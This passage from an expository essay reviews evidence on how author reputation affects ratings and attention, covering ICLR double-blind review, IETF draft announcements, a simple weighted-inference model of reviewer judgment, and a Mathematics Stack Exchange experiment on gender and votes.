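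The change had no detectable effect on which authors had papers accepted. Sun and colleagues counted about half of the papers as accepted, including some that the conference had only invited to a workshop. With so many counted, many papers by prestigious authors would have been included even without the benefit of their authors' reputations.

Sun and colleagues found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations in their first two years than papers it rejected in 2017, even though the two sets had similar ratings relative to other papers in their year. They took this as a sign that double-blind reviewers were better at picking out weak papers.

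Other explanations are possible because authors changed when they made their papers public. In 2017, 12% of papers first appeared after the conference's decision, but in 2018 55% did. Because of this shift, Sun and colleagues avoided comparing accepted papers, since acceptance itself brings citations. The shift may also affect rejected papers, because authors who wait may be less well known or less sure of their work. The citation gap was largest among papers that appeared after the decision. Sun and colleagues argue that reviewers were least likely to know who had written them, but these papers' authors had also chosen to wait.

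Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality here. New ideas often take longer than two years to attract citations, so double-blind reviewers might have rejected more of the unusual work. Hiding names did not detectably change how acceptance varied with prestige, so if double-blind reviewers did choose better papers, the reason was probably something other than a smaller reputation effect.

A different reform may have done more to weaken the link between prestige and acceptance. In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten possible scores with four, and the link weakened by about 40%. With fewer scores to choose from, reviewers may have less opportunity to add a point for a familiar name. But this result also comes from comparing two years, so anything else that changed in 2020 could have contributed.

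### Papers whose authors were already public

ICLR still hides names from reviewers, but it lets authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper with their names on it, before review begins. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They classed a paper as "open" if its preprint appeared before review started and "blind" if no preprint had appeared by the time of the decisions. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between.

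The researchers sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and measured how much a paper's average rating rose with each tier. Papers usually have several authors, so they tried three ways of assigning a tier to a paper. Ratings run from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.

| Institution used for the paper | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Difference | Difference from bottom tier to top | p-value |
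|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Prestigious institutions got higher ratings even for blind papers, as we would expect if they produce better work, but the gap was larger for open papers. Averaged across all authors, the top tier led the bottom tier by 0.45 points among blind papers and 0.64 among open ones. Moving about one review in ten up a single step, for example from 4 to 6, would produce the extra 0.19 points.

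The evidence for the difference is moderate at best. The difference could easily be due to chance when the first author's institution determines the tier. Only the last row would remain significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 after correcting for the three versions tried. Zhao and colleagues also measured reputation by citations and other publication records. Most of these measures showed a difference in the same direction, but the team did not test those differences because the data covered too few authors.

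Authors who post preprints also tend to come from more prestigious universities (average world rank 343, against 427 for those who don't), so the split between open and blind papers isn't random. If researchers at leading institutions are more likely to post only their strongest papers, ratings will rise more steeply with reputation among open papers even if no reviewer looks at a name. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on the reputation effect, not a causal estimate. They also had AI models review the same papers with different descriptions of the author, but that can't show how human reviewers behaved.

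Yet the gap could also understate the effect of knowing the author, because reviewers may not have seen a paper's public preprint. Shah cites figures from NeurIPS 2019, where 21% of papers with preprints had at least one reviewer who had seen them. If the share was the same at ICLR 2026, and those papers accounted for the whole 0.19-point gap, the average effect on them would be about 0.9 points. Nobody knows the true share. A software fault also exposed authors' identities at ICLR in November 2025, after review had begun, which may have blurred the split further.

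An earlier study of ICLR casts some doubt on the finding. Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated how much posting an early preprint affected acceptance over five years. The effect was small and similar for high- and low-reputation authors. Zhao and colleagues cite this result to justify dividing papers by whether they had a preprint. But if preprints reveal names to reviewers, and reviewers favour well-known authors, posting a preprint should have helped those authors more.

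Open and blind papers differed mostly near the border between acceptance and rejection. Zhao and colleagues calculated that among open papers, one extra tier of prestige, measured by the most prestigious author's institution, raised a paper's chance of reaching an average rating of 2 by 0.2 percentage points, of reaching 4.5 by 2.5 points, and of reaching 7 by 0.3 points. These increases include the effect of any real differences in quality.

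This pattern could appear even if reviewers paid no more attention to names on borderline papers than on others. Most papers have ratings near the middle, so a name that added the same amount to every rating would lift more papers past 4.5 than past 2 or 7. The consequence for authors is the same either way, because a small change in rating can alter the decision on a paper near the middle.

### Studies that found little or no effect

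The largest test using identical content found that an author's affiliation had almost no effect on ratings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a paper's abstract. Everyone in a field read the same abstract, but the researchers varied whether its listed author worked at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad.

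On a scale from 4 to 20, the estimated effects of the affiliation were close to zero, with 99% intervals running from −0.26 to 0.28. Of 36 comparisons within fields, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. One of those two went against the more prestigious university: political scientists were less willing to pick its abstract for a conference. These results are for an affiliation shown in a survey where the ratings had no consequences, and Nielsen and colleagues thought the effect might be larger in real reviewing.

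There is some evidence that knowing who the author is can affect expert reviewers' verdicts. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study of medical conference abstracts in which single-blind review favoured authors from prestigious American institutions. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the study covered 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association between 2000 and 2004.

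Shah tested whether seeing the authors' names changes a verdict that a reviewer has already reached. At the theoretical computer science conference ITCS 2023, reviewers submitted a review without seeing the names, then saw them and could revise it. Shah analysed 451 reviews, leaving out those by committee members who could already read someone else's review of the same paper. Reviewers changed their overall score in only 7.1% of the analysed reviews, and the changes had no detectable link to the rank of the authors' institutions. But reviewers may be reluctant to revise a finished review, so names could still have influenced their scores if they had seen the names at the start.

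Four leading economics journals may instead be harder on prolific authors. According to Huber and colleagues, Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers by prolific authors later received more citations than other papers, which suggested that reviewers and editors had held them to a higher standard. Merton's interviews would suggest another explanation, that famous authors attract more citations for equally good work, but Card and DellaVigna rejected it based on a survey of economists.

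Other disagreements come from the choice of statistics. After the database conference SIGMOD adopted double-blind review in 2001, Madden and DeWitt found no change in the acceptance of senior authors, but Tung analysed the same data with a more standard test and found one.

In *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, Frachtenberg and McConville (2022) deliberately produced contradictory results by comparing the most prominent author of each accepted paper at 56 computer systems conferences. Authors at single-blind conferences had more publications, which might suggest that names helped. Authors at double-blind conferences had a higher h-index, a measure that combines publications and citations, which suggests the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant. Since the conferences don't publish the names of rejected authors, neither comparison can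 show how reviewers treated them.

### Why field estimates are smaller than Huber's

We can compare these studies by expressing each effect as a share of the rating scale. If "reject" counts as 0, "major revision" as 1, "minor revision" as 2 and "accept" as 3, the average verdict in the experiment by Huber and colleagues was 0.47 under Inoua's name and 1.57 under Smith's, a difference of 37% of the scale. The gap in the ICLR 2026 data is 0.6% to 1.9% of the scale, and the estimate from ICLR's switch to double-blind review is about 1%, though it could be as high as 6%. The scales aren't equivalent, but that can hardly explain such a large difference between the studies.

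Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of authors. Smith had more than a thousand times as many citations as Inoua. At a conference, many reviewers have never heard of most authors, even those in the top third by prestige. A well-known university is also a weaker cue than a Nobel laureate's name, because its researchers vary widely in ability.

Field studies also average over every kind of submission, including papers that reviewers would accept or reject no matter who wrote them. Huber and colleagues used one paper that reviewers disagreed about, and they printed the author's name on it. At ICLR, many reviewers of "open" papers probably never learned who the authors were, while some reviewers of "blind" papers may have guessed. Both make the two groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect.

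Measures of prestige are imprecise too. Sun and colleagues checked 100 of the authors they had matched to a citation record and found that 78% of the matches were correct. As with gold badges on Stack Exchange, a crude measure tends to weaken the measured link between prestige and ratings, which makes any change in that link harder to detect.

For most submissions, the author's name probably moves the average rating by at most a few percent of the scale, which matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold. The effect can be many times larger when the author is famous throughout the field and reviewers disagree about the paper.

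## Why do evaluators give known authors better marks?

A reviewer who rates a paper higher under a Nobel laureate's name may be making a reasonable guess about its quality, but may also have read it more carefully, gone easy on a famous person, or expected the editor to like it. Any of these would raise the rating, so we can't infer the cause from the size of the reputation effect. But each explanation implies different conditions under which the effect should shrink.

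| Explanation | Why the known author does better | When the effect should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Readers treat a good record as evidence of a good text | When readers can easily see how good the text is |
| Attention | More people open the text, or they read it more carefully | When everyone has to read the text closely |
| Liking for status | Readers favour prominent people or hold them to a lower standard | Not necessarily when quality is clear, because readers aren't using the name to judge quality |
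| Conformity | Readers back the author they expect others to back | When verdicts are private and nobody gains by agreeing |

### Combining the text with the name

Someone who reads a text forms an impression of its quality, but the impression may be wrong, especially if the reader is in a hurry or doesn't know the subject well. The author's record is additional evidence. If quality and reading errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

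estimate = w × s + (1 − w) × m

Here s is the impression, and m is the prior mean, the average quality the reader expects from this kind of author. The weight w is between 0 and 1:

w = (spread of quality)² ÷ [(spread of quality)² + (typical reading error)²]

Suppose a reader's impression of a text is 6 out of 10, and the reader expects 7 from a known author and 5 from an unknown one. If quality within each group varies by about 2 points and the reader's impressions are off by about 2, then w, the weight on the impression, is 2² ÷ (2² + 2²) = 0.5. The text gets 6.5 under the known name and 5.5 under the unknown one. If a more careful reading cuts the error to 1 point, w rises to 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8, and the marks are 6.2 and 5.8. The gap falls from 1 point to 0.4, although the reader's expectations of the two authors haven't changed.

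A reader who sees no name will expect something in between, such as 6, and give a mark in between. This matches the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, where the rejection rate for the anonymous version fell between the rates for the versions naming the laureate and his junior co-author. But Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of the figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. For features like these, w should be close to 1, so the name should hardly matter. Perhaps the reviewers didn't look closely, or their good opinion of Smith raised their ratings of everything in the paper.

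The formula can also help explain why Nielsen and colleagues found almost no effect of an author's university. The scientists in that study read only an abstract, so their impressions were probably imprecise. Suppose they gave equal weight to the abstract and to their prior expectations. Even an effect of 0.28 points, the top of the study's interval, would then mean they expected work from the more prestigious university to be only 0.56 points better on a scale from 4 to 20. So scientists may learn very little about a particular paper from the name of its author's university.

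Sociologists have used similar reasoning to explain the advantages of well-regarded companies. Podolny (1992), in *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition*, defined a producer's status as how good the market perceives its product to be compared with its competitors'. He proposed only a "loose linkage" between this perception and actual quality. Readers can therefore apply the formula correctly and still give inaccurate marks if they misjudge how good each group's work is.

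### A rise in status after publication

If evaluators infer quality from an author's status, a rise in that status should help a text most when its quality is uncertain. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this in *Matthew* with scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, had appointed as investigators. The appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large research budget that may improve a scientist's later work, so the researchers looked at papers published before the appointment.

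The researchers paired papers by future Howard Hughes investigators with papers by scientists who had won an early-career prize but not a Howard Hughes appointment. Both papers in a pair had appeared in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and a similar citation history up to the appointment. The researchers found a suitable match for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers by future investigators.

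Citations to the investigators' papers rose slightly in the first year after the appointment and then fell back. Most of the gain went to papers from the year just before the appointment. These received about 3 more citations than their matches in the first year and 24 more over ten years, by which time the average matched paper had 68. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that 24 extra citations would move such a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

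Within this group of recent papers, the gain depended on the kind of paper and the kind of scientist:

| Recent papers | Extra citations per year |
|---|---|
| In less-cited journals | 2.6 |
| In more-cited journals | 1.3 |
| On newer topics | 2.3 |
| On established topics | 0.8 |
| Drawing mostly on other fields | 3.5 |
| Drawing mostly on their own field | 0.9 |
| By less-cited investigators | 2.9 |
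| By highly cited investigators | 0.3 |

The first six rows fit the uncertainty prediction. Readers can rely less on the journal's standing when it is low, and they may find new or cross-field work harder to judge. The last two rows fit inference for a different reason. Readers already expected good work from highly cited scientists, so the appointment had little effect on m.

The evidence is weakest for the papers that gained most, those published in the year before the appointment, because their short citation histories gave the researchers little to match them on. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra citations came from people outside the scientific elite, the group from which the selection committee comes, so it is unlikely that committee members were just citing their own choices. But they may still have been good at predicting which papers would succeed, in which case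 those papers' citations would have risen without the appointment.

All the scientists in the comparison were already distinguished, too, so the appointment probably raised their status by much less than the gap between an unknown author and a Nobel laureate. Unlike marks, citations depend on whether people come across a paper. An appointment may lead them to look up the new investigator's recent work without changing what they think of it.

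### When the name decides what gets read

A reader choosing what to open has almost no impression of the text yet, so the weight w is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the prior mean m. Suppose the reader opens only texts they expect to deserve at least 6. If the prior mean is 7 for the known author and 5 for the unknown one, the reader will open the known author's text and skip the other, even if both would have left an impression of 6.

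The best evidence on attention comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation in which engineers and computer scientists write technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, called an Internet Draft. Members discuss it by email, and the authors revise it in response. The IETF eventually publishes the draft or, if it goes six months without a revision, lets it expire.

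Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, relied on how the IETF announced these drafts. Clerical staff typed each draft's title, abstract and list of authors into an email to members. When many drafts came in at once, usually just before one of the organisation's three annual meetings, the staff often replaced some of the names with "et al." Whether members saw a prominent author's name in the email therefore depended largely on how busy the staff were. Anyone who opened the draft could still see the full list on its front page.

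According to *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the IETF published high-status authors' proposals more often than low-status authors', and as much as three-quarters of that gap came from the names. An earlier draft, *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (2009), puts the share at about two-thirds and gives the details. It covers 3,719 proposals that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. The measure of status was whether any of the authors had chaired an IETF working group, a job similar to editing a journal. The simplest model gives these publication rates:

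| Authors | Names in the email | "Et al." in place of the name | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one chair | 15.6% | 3.9% | 11.7 points |
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.4% | 5.1 points |

Proposals with "et al." did worse whether or not a chair wrote them. Many arrived in the rush before a meeting, when authors had hurried and members had too much to read. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore assumed that the rush caused the drop for authors who weren't chairs, and subtracted that drop from the one for chairs. The remaining 6.6 points are their estimate of the effect of a chair's name. Chairs led other authors by 10.1 points when the email named them, so the name accounts for 65% of the lead (6.6 ÷ 10.1).

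This calculation assumes that the rush lowered everyone's chance of publication by the same number of percentage points. Proportionally, chairs lost three-quarters of their chance and other authors lost over nine-tenths, so we could equally conclude that "et al." hurt chairs less. A more detailed model in the same draft is more convincing. It controls for how soon the next meeting was and adds the authors' past IETF publications as a second measure of status. The general penalty for "et al." shrinks to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. But when the email leaves out their names, authors with many past publications still lose 78% of the advantage those publications bring.

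Whether a chair's name is missing makes almost no difference once that model accounts for past publications. Members may have cared more about an author's record of successful proposals than about whether the author was a chair, as the inference explanation predicts. It is hard to be sure, because the people with the longest records were often the chairs.

Names also affected how much members discussed a proposal. Proposals from chairs came up on 0.68 more mailing lists than other proposals, but this advantage shrank by 0.48 lists when "et al." hid the chair's name. Authors also revised their proposals fewer times when the name was hidden. Email replies, a more direct measure of debate, fell too, but that could be due to chance.

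A name can therefore improve the work itself. If members comment on a known author's proposal and ignore an equally good one by a newcomer, the known author can fix mistakes that the newcomer never hears about. By the time the IETF decides what to publish, the known author's proposal may be better. An identical-content test would miss this because it holds the text fixed.

The estimate may also be too low because members might have guessed that "et al." sometimes hid an important person, as Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming (2008) pointed out in an even earlier version.

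*Status, Quality, and Attention* also reports that the effect disappears for proposals that had already passed some screening. Working groups had often commissioned these proposals, members gave them more scrutiny, and the IETF published 47% of them, compared with 7% of the others. Under both the attention and inference explanations, the name should matter less if everyone reads a proposal carefully.

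The 2009 draft gives weaker support for this than the word "disappears" suggests. Among 1,326 working-group proposals, the estimated effect of hiding a chair's name is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the 6.6 points found among ordinary proposals. When the measure is past publications, the estimated loss from a missing name is 3.9 points per unit for working-group proposals and 3.1 for ordinary ones, though only the estimate for ordinary proposals is statistically significant. The loss equals 41% of the advantage that past publications bring to working-group proposals, compared with 78% for ordinary ones. The effect may well weaken with more scrutiny, but these data can't show that it disappears.

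The reviewers had all agreed to read Smith's paper, so their choice of what to read can't explain why they preferred it. They might still have read it more carefully when they saw his name on it, as Merton believed scientists do with work by eminent colleagues.

### A lower bar for famous authors

Some readers may favour prominent authors without believing that their work is better. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. They distinguish it from statistical discrimination, in which people use someone's group to estimate something they can't observe, as in the formula above.

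Using reputation as evidence of quality and favoring famous people can both look like a double standard. Suppose an editor accepts papers that they expect to deserve at least 6, and gives equal weight to their impression of the paper and the author's prior mean (w = 0.5). A known author with a prior mean of 7 needs an impression of at least 5, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6. An unknown author with a prior mean of 5 needs at least 7. If the editor's expectations are right, the papers that only just get in will be equally good on average for both authors. If the editor also likes famous people and accepts their papers at an estimate of 5.5, the famous authors' borderline papers will be worse.

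The economist Gary Becker proposed using later outcomes to detect this kind of favouritism. Simcoe and Waguespack applied his idea by counting citations to 479 published IETF proposals. If the IETF had held chairs to a lower standard, their published proposals should have received fewer citations than other people's.

Later IETF documents cited work by IETF chairs about seven times as often as other work, before controls for other differences. But these citations came from the same community and may reflect the chairs' status. Citations in American patents, whose writers have less reason to flatter an IETF chair, showed no clear difference. In academic articles, with a full set of controls, chairs received fewer citations, while authors with more past publications received more. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that IETF members were using names to predict quality.

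The test has another weakness, which they acknowledge. It compares averages, but a lower bar for known authors affects the borderline papers. For example, known authors might publish papers worth 5, 9 and 10, while unknown authors publish papers worth 6, 7 and 8. The known authors' average would be higher, at 8 against 7, even though the paper worth 5 would have been rejected under an unknown name.

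The wine trade offers better evidence of a taste for status. In 1855, a classification sorted 61 wine producers in the Médoc region of Bordeaux into five classes. It has stayed essentially the same for more than 150 years, so a producer's class doesn't reflect later changes in the quality of its wine. Malter (2014), in *On the Causality and Cause of Returns to Organizational Status*, used the classification to study how status affects prices. In his dissertation, *Essays on high-status fallacies*, he found that a higher class raised prices, and that a taste for high-status wine was enough to cause this without uncertainty about quality.

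Wine buyers, though, may want a famous label to impress their guests. A person who upvotes a famous programmer's answer or recommends a laureate's paper gains much less from the association. People don't always like those with high status, either. *Denigration of Heroes* (2014) examines a common tendency to suspect them of being inauthentic.

### Backing the author others will back

Evaluators sometimes care more about what other people will think than about their own opinion. On a prize committee that has to agree on a winner, each member might privately consider two candidates equally good but expect the others to see the better-known one as the safe choice. They would then all vote for that candidate, even though none of them thinks the candidate's work is better.

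In experiments by sociologists, participants have chosen the higher-status option even though status gave them no useful information about quality and nobody involved preferred that option. Needing to coordinate and knowing whom most people would consider better were enough to produce this effect.

This fits a broader view that groups maintain status together. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, describe status as a form of inequality based on esteem, respect and honour. According to Ridgeway (2017), groups follow implicit rules that give more esteem and influence to the members whose contributions they expect to be most valuable. A reviewer who dismisses a famous author's paper breaks such a rule and may expect the editor to ask for a justification.

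People can also follow others because they take popularity as a sign of quality. Lynn, Simpson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Why is the Pack Persuasive?* by asking participants which of two candidates they chose and what they thought of each. In their first experiment, 103 people picked a partner for an online word game after seeing both candidates' scores in a practice round. Some also saw what percentage of earlier players had supposedly wanted each candidate.

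The weaker candidate's competence rating rose from 3.38 to 3.82 out of 5 when participants read that 85% of players had wanted that person. The same figure raised the stronger candidate's rating from 3.68 to 4.00. Participants chose alone and believed that a good partner would help them win a prize, so they had little reason to conform. They seem to have believed that the popular candidate really was better, even though they could see the practice scores.

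A second experiment used a visual game with a made-up skill. When popularity was the only relevant difference between two candidates, 71% of participants chose the more popular one. Popularity no longer predicted the choice once the researchers adjusted for participants' ratings of each candidate's competence. This supports the idea that people infer competence from popularity, although some participants may have rated a candidate highly to justify a choice they had already settled on.

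After the game, participants rated their partner's skill. The researchers had programmed every partner to do about as well as the participant. Participants who had chosen the popular candidate rated their partner 4.23 on average, and those who had chosen the less popular one gave 4.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Popularity apparently no longer mattered once participants had seen their partner play, as we would expect if w had risen close to 1. However, participants had chosen their own partners, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

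It is harder to explain why the practice scores in the first experiment didn't have the same effect. Lynn and colleagues speculate that popularity matters mainly while people are still comparing candidates, regardless of what else they know about the candidates. If so, seeing a text's quality more clearly may protect reviewers less than the formula suggests, because their job is to compare texts.

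### Which explanations hold up

Inference and attention are the best-supported explanations, but they are hard to separate because readers decide what to open by guessing what will be worth their time. People vote faster when they can see names, which fits both inference and favouritism. Gold badges had a larger effect on Stack Exchange's English site than on its mathematics site. Inference could explain this, but so could the sites' different users and customs. The comparisons between old and new scientific papers, and between screened and unscreened IETF proposals, have similar problems.

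Sensible inference probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Smith's name improved reviewers' opinion of tables they could examine for themselves. It is unknown whether the rest comes from favouritism, conformity or careless reading. Conformity is plausible wherever evaluators have to reach agreement or defend their verdicts, but participants in the experiments that isolate it didn't review papers or vote on posts.

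None of these studies randomly varied both the author's name and how easily readers could judge the text. A programming site could do this by showing the same answer under different names, with or without the result of an automatic test of the code. If readers use the name to infer quality, it should matter much less when the result is visible. If it matters just as much, readers are using it for something other than predicting whether the code works. The test would also give researchers a measure of quality that, unlike citations, doesn't depend on the author's fame.

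A site could separate attention from judgment by independently randomising whether names appear in the list of posts and whether they appear on the page with the full text. Names in the list would affect who opens a post, and names on the page would affect how those readers rate it. A journal could test for conformity by telling some reviewers that their colleagues will see their scores and promising others that the scores will stay private. If a famous name raises scores more when colleagues will see them, some reviewers are favouring the author they expect others to favour.

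## What happens when reputation is built from votes that reputation has already moved?

When readers upvote an answer partly because its author has a good reputation, the site adds their votes to that reputation. The next reader then treats the higher reputation score as new evidence, although part of it only reflects what earlier readers believed about the author. An author's early lead can therefore outlast its cause. How long it lasts depends on how the site turns votes into reputation and on which authors get the most readers.

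### Two equally good authors

Suppose Iris and Hugo both write texts that deserve 6 out of 10. By luck, Iris starts with a reputation of 7 and Hugo with 5. Readers judge each text's quality correctly but give equal weight to the author's reputation, so every mark is the average of the two.

| | Iris's mark | Hugo's mark | Gap in latest mark | Gap in total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
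| First text | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Second text | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Third text | 6.125 | 5.875 | 0.25 | 3.75 |

If the latest mark replaces the old reputation, the gap halves with every text and soon almost disappears. The last column shows Iris's lead in total points if the site adds up all the marks while readers still go by the latest one. Her lead grows towards 4, even though readers end up marking the two authors almost identically.

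A site could also show the average of all an author's marks, counting the starting reputation as the first. The gap then falls from 2 to 1.5 after one text and 1.25 after two, and is still 0.23 after 99. It would be 0.02 after 99 texts if readers had ignored reputation and marked every text 6. The early luck lasts longer when readers consider reputation because it affects each new mark.

A reader who knew how the marks were produced could undo the double counting. Iris got 6.5 when her reputation was 7, so her text alone must have seemed worth 2 × 6.5 − 7 = 6. The same calculation for Hugo, 2 × 5.5 − 5, also gives 6. Few people will do this arithmetic, but some may roughly allow for the double counting.

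### When the leader also gets more readers

A lead of 4 points matters little once both authors have hundreds, unless points also bring readers. Suppose now that each vote is worth one point, and that the chance of getting the next vote is proportional to the points an author already has. Iris has 7 of the 12 points, so her chance is 7/12. Her expected share after the next vote is:

(7 + 7/12) ÷ 13 = 7/12

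Her expected share therefore stays at 58% however many votes follow, but her expected lead grows with the total. When she and Hugo have 1,200 points between them, Iris can expect 700 and Hugo 500. That is an expected lead of 200 points, up from 2, even though they are equally good authors.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The final share can be far from the expected share, because early votes affect all the later ones. Hugo has a 27% chance of being ahead in the long run. If both authors start with a single point, every final split is equally likely, so they are as likely to end up near 95 to 5 as near 50 to 50.

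Attention proportional to points is the boundary between two outcomes. If attention rises more slowly than points, equally good authors eventually draw level, and if it rises faster, one of them ends up with nearly all the points. In *Aggregating partial, local evaluations to achieve global ranking*, Laureti, Moret and Zhang found a similar boundary in a model of online voting. When voters followed earlier votes, proportional attention marked the transition between trustworthy and biased reputations.

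In interviews with Paul and colleagues, Quora users described both parts of this process. One said that people with many followers get upvotes even for answers that make no sense. According to one participant, once a long answer has many upvotes, "nobody sees any of the other answers". These are impressions, and popular users may often write better answers.

### An experiment with mathematics questions

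If reputation reflects earlier readers' biases, later readers may take that into account. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg studied this on Mathematics Stack Exchange in *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (2019), using gender as the source of the bias.

The researchers wrote 280 original questions at advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. They assigned them at random to 280 accounts, half with male and half with female usernames. Half of the accounts were new. Research assistants had built up the others by posting until each had at least 100 points, enough to put it in the top quarter of the site's users. These accounts averaged 155 points.

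Before posting the experimental questions, the researchers gave the established accounts new names, switching the gender for half of those that had earned their points under a man's name and half of those that had earned them under a woman's. The site showed the new names on all the old posts too. Without the switch, the established accounts with women's names would all have earned their points under women's names, and might have needed better posts to reach 100 points.

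The researchers also posted 140 answers to other people's questions from a separate set of new accounts. The assistant who wrote each answer did not know whether a colleague would post it under a male or a female name. After the researchers excluded a few posts because of errors or early closure, 273 questions and 135 answers remained. The table shows the average reputation points each kind of post earned in its first week.

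| Posts | Female username | Male username | Men's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, new accounts | 4.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| Questions, established accounts | 7.0 | 3.9 | −3.2 | −5.8 to −0.5 |
| Answers, new accounts | 4.6 | 3.2 | −1.4 | −3.3 to 0.5 |

On new accounts, questions under women's names earned 38% fewer points than questions under men's, but on established accounts they earned more. Each gap was about six-tenths of a vote. Answers showed no statistically significant difference, though the estimate was higher for women.

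Each row covers only about 135 posts, and the two intervals for questions barely exclude zero. The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either gap alone, because the gap changes by 6.0 points between new and established accounts, with a standard error of 1.9. A few popular posts can't explain the reversal, because it also appears in the share of questions with any upvotes. On new accounts, 56% of women's questions and 73% of men's got at least one upvote. On established accounts, 65% of women's and 42% of men's did.

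Reputation itself had no clear effect on average in the experiment. Taking men and women together, questions from new accounts earned 6.1 points and those from established accounts 5.4, a difference of −0.7 (95% interval about −2.6 to 1.2). Bohren and colleagues suggest that voters expect more from established users, so an easy calculus question might earn an upvote for a newcomer but not for someone with privileges on the site. The established accounts also averaged only 155 reputation points, while leading users have thousands, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that a celebrated name attracts votes.

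### Why readers might come to favour women

The researchers explain the reversal with a model that extends the earlier formula for combining an impression of a text with an expectation about its author. For someone's first post, it gives:

men's lead = (1 − w) × (expectation for men − expectation for women) + dislike

Here w is again the weight readers put on their own impression of the text. "Dislike" is the amount they take off a woman's mark however good they think her post is. When quality is easy to see, w is close to 1 and the difference in expectations hardly matters, but any dislike still lowers the mark. Under the site's guidelines, voters should consider whether a question is interesting, useful or well researched, which leaves room for opinion. For an answer, they mainly have to decide whether it is correct. A gap on questions and none on answers therefore suggests lower expectations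 of women rather than dislike.

Suppose readers expect 6 from men and 4 from women, and w is 0.5. A man and a woman each post a first question, and both get a mark of 6. The man's question must have looked like a 6, because 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. The woman's must have looked like an 8, because 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so she needed a better question to get the same mark.

Now a second reader with the same expectations sees both authors' records. This reader can work out that the woman's question looked like an 8, but also knows that the impression may have been wrong and that one good question may have been luck. If lasting ability accounts for half of the variation in quality, and luck for the other half, the reader should move a quarter of the way from the old expectation of 4 towards the 8. The new expectation for the woman is 5, while the man's stays at 6. In general:

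new expectation = (1 − r) × old expectation + r × mark

where r is the share of the variation in quality that comes from lasting ability. For the woman this is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. If two people get the same mark, the gap between the expectations for them shrinks by the fraction r. Since r is less than 1, the gap can't close completely or change direction. Bohren and colleagues prove this for a series of marks, and their online appendix extends the result to a second post after an upvote, when readers can vote only up or down.

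If readers disagree, the model can produce a reversal, in which some of them come to expect more from the woman than from the man. Some readers expect 6 from men and 4 from women, and assume everyone else does too. Others expect 6 from both but know that the first group exists. A reader in the second group sees that the woman's first question got a 6. If a biased reader gave that mark, the question looked like an 8, and the expectation for her should rise a quarter of the way from 6 to 8, to 6.5. If an unbiased reader gave it, the expectation should stay at 6. The reader can't tell which happened, so the sensible estimate lies between 6 and 6.5, which is higher than the 6 expected from the man.

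This doesn't guarantee that the average reader favours the woman, because biased readers still expect only 5 from her. The overall gap reverses only if biased readers are few and the others strongly suspect that a biased reader gave her first mark. They will suspect this if the mark was very low, or if her second question looks so good that the first was probably better than its mark. Women's true average can't be both 4 and 6, so at least one group must be wrong, which is why Bohren and colleagues take the reversal as evidence of mistaken beliefs.

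The reversal alone can't rule out dislike, though. If some voters mark women down out of dislike and fair-minded voters know it, the fair-minded voters will again conclude that a woman with 155 points had to do better work to earn them. The case against dislike therefore depends on the answers, because dislike should have lowered women's marks there too. The gender gaps on questions and answers differ by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6, which is reasonably strong evidence. But people who dislike women might restrain themselves when an answer is plainly correct, because the prejudice would be harder to excuse. Bohren and colleagues doubt this, since votes are anonymous and most of the difference came from people not voting rather than from downvotes.

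The model also works only if biased readers are a minority who together produce the large gap on new accounts. If one voter in five were biased, each would have to favour men by five times the average gap. This is possible, but the experiment didn't measure what individual voters believed. Voters may also enjoy supporting a woman who has succeeded in a mostly male community, without inferring anything about her earlier work.

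Bohren and colleagues checked other explanations in the site's records of 315,792 users. If less able women left the site sooner than less able men, the women who stayed would be better on average, and readers would be right to favour them. But men and women with similar records left at similar rates. The researchers also found no sign that women's ability varied more or less than men's. As in the experiment, questions from newer women earned less than men's and questions from established women earned more, though the size of the gaps depended on the method of analysis.

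### Equal points for unequal work

Reputation is built from past votes, so if women need better posts to get the same votes, a woman has had to write better posts than a man with the same reputation. Someone who looked only at established accounts would miss this and conclude that the site favoured women.

With a new account, a man earning 7.5 points a question would need about 13 questions to go from 1 point to 100. A woman posting questions of the same quality would need about 21, at 4.7 points each. This assumes that the gap stays the same until they reach 100 points and that neither of them posts answers. Posting answers would probably make the difference smaller.

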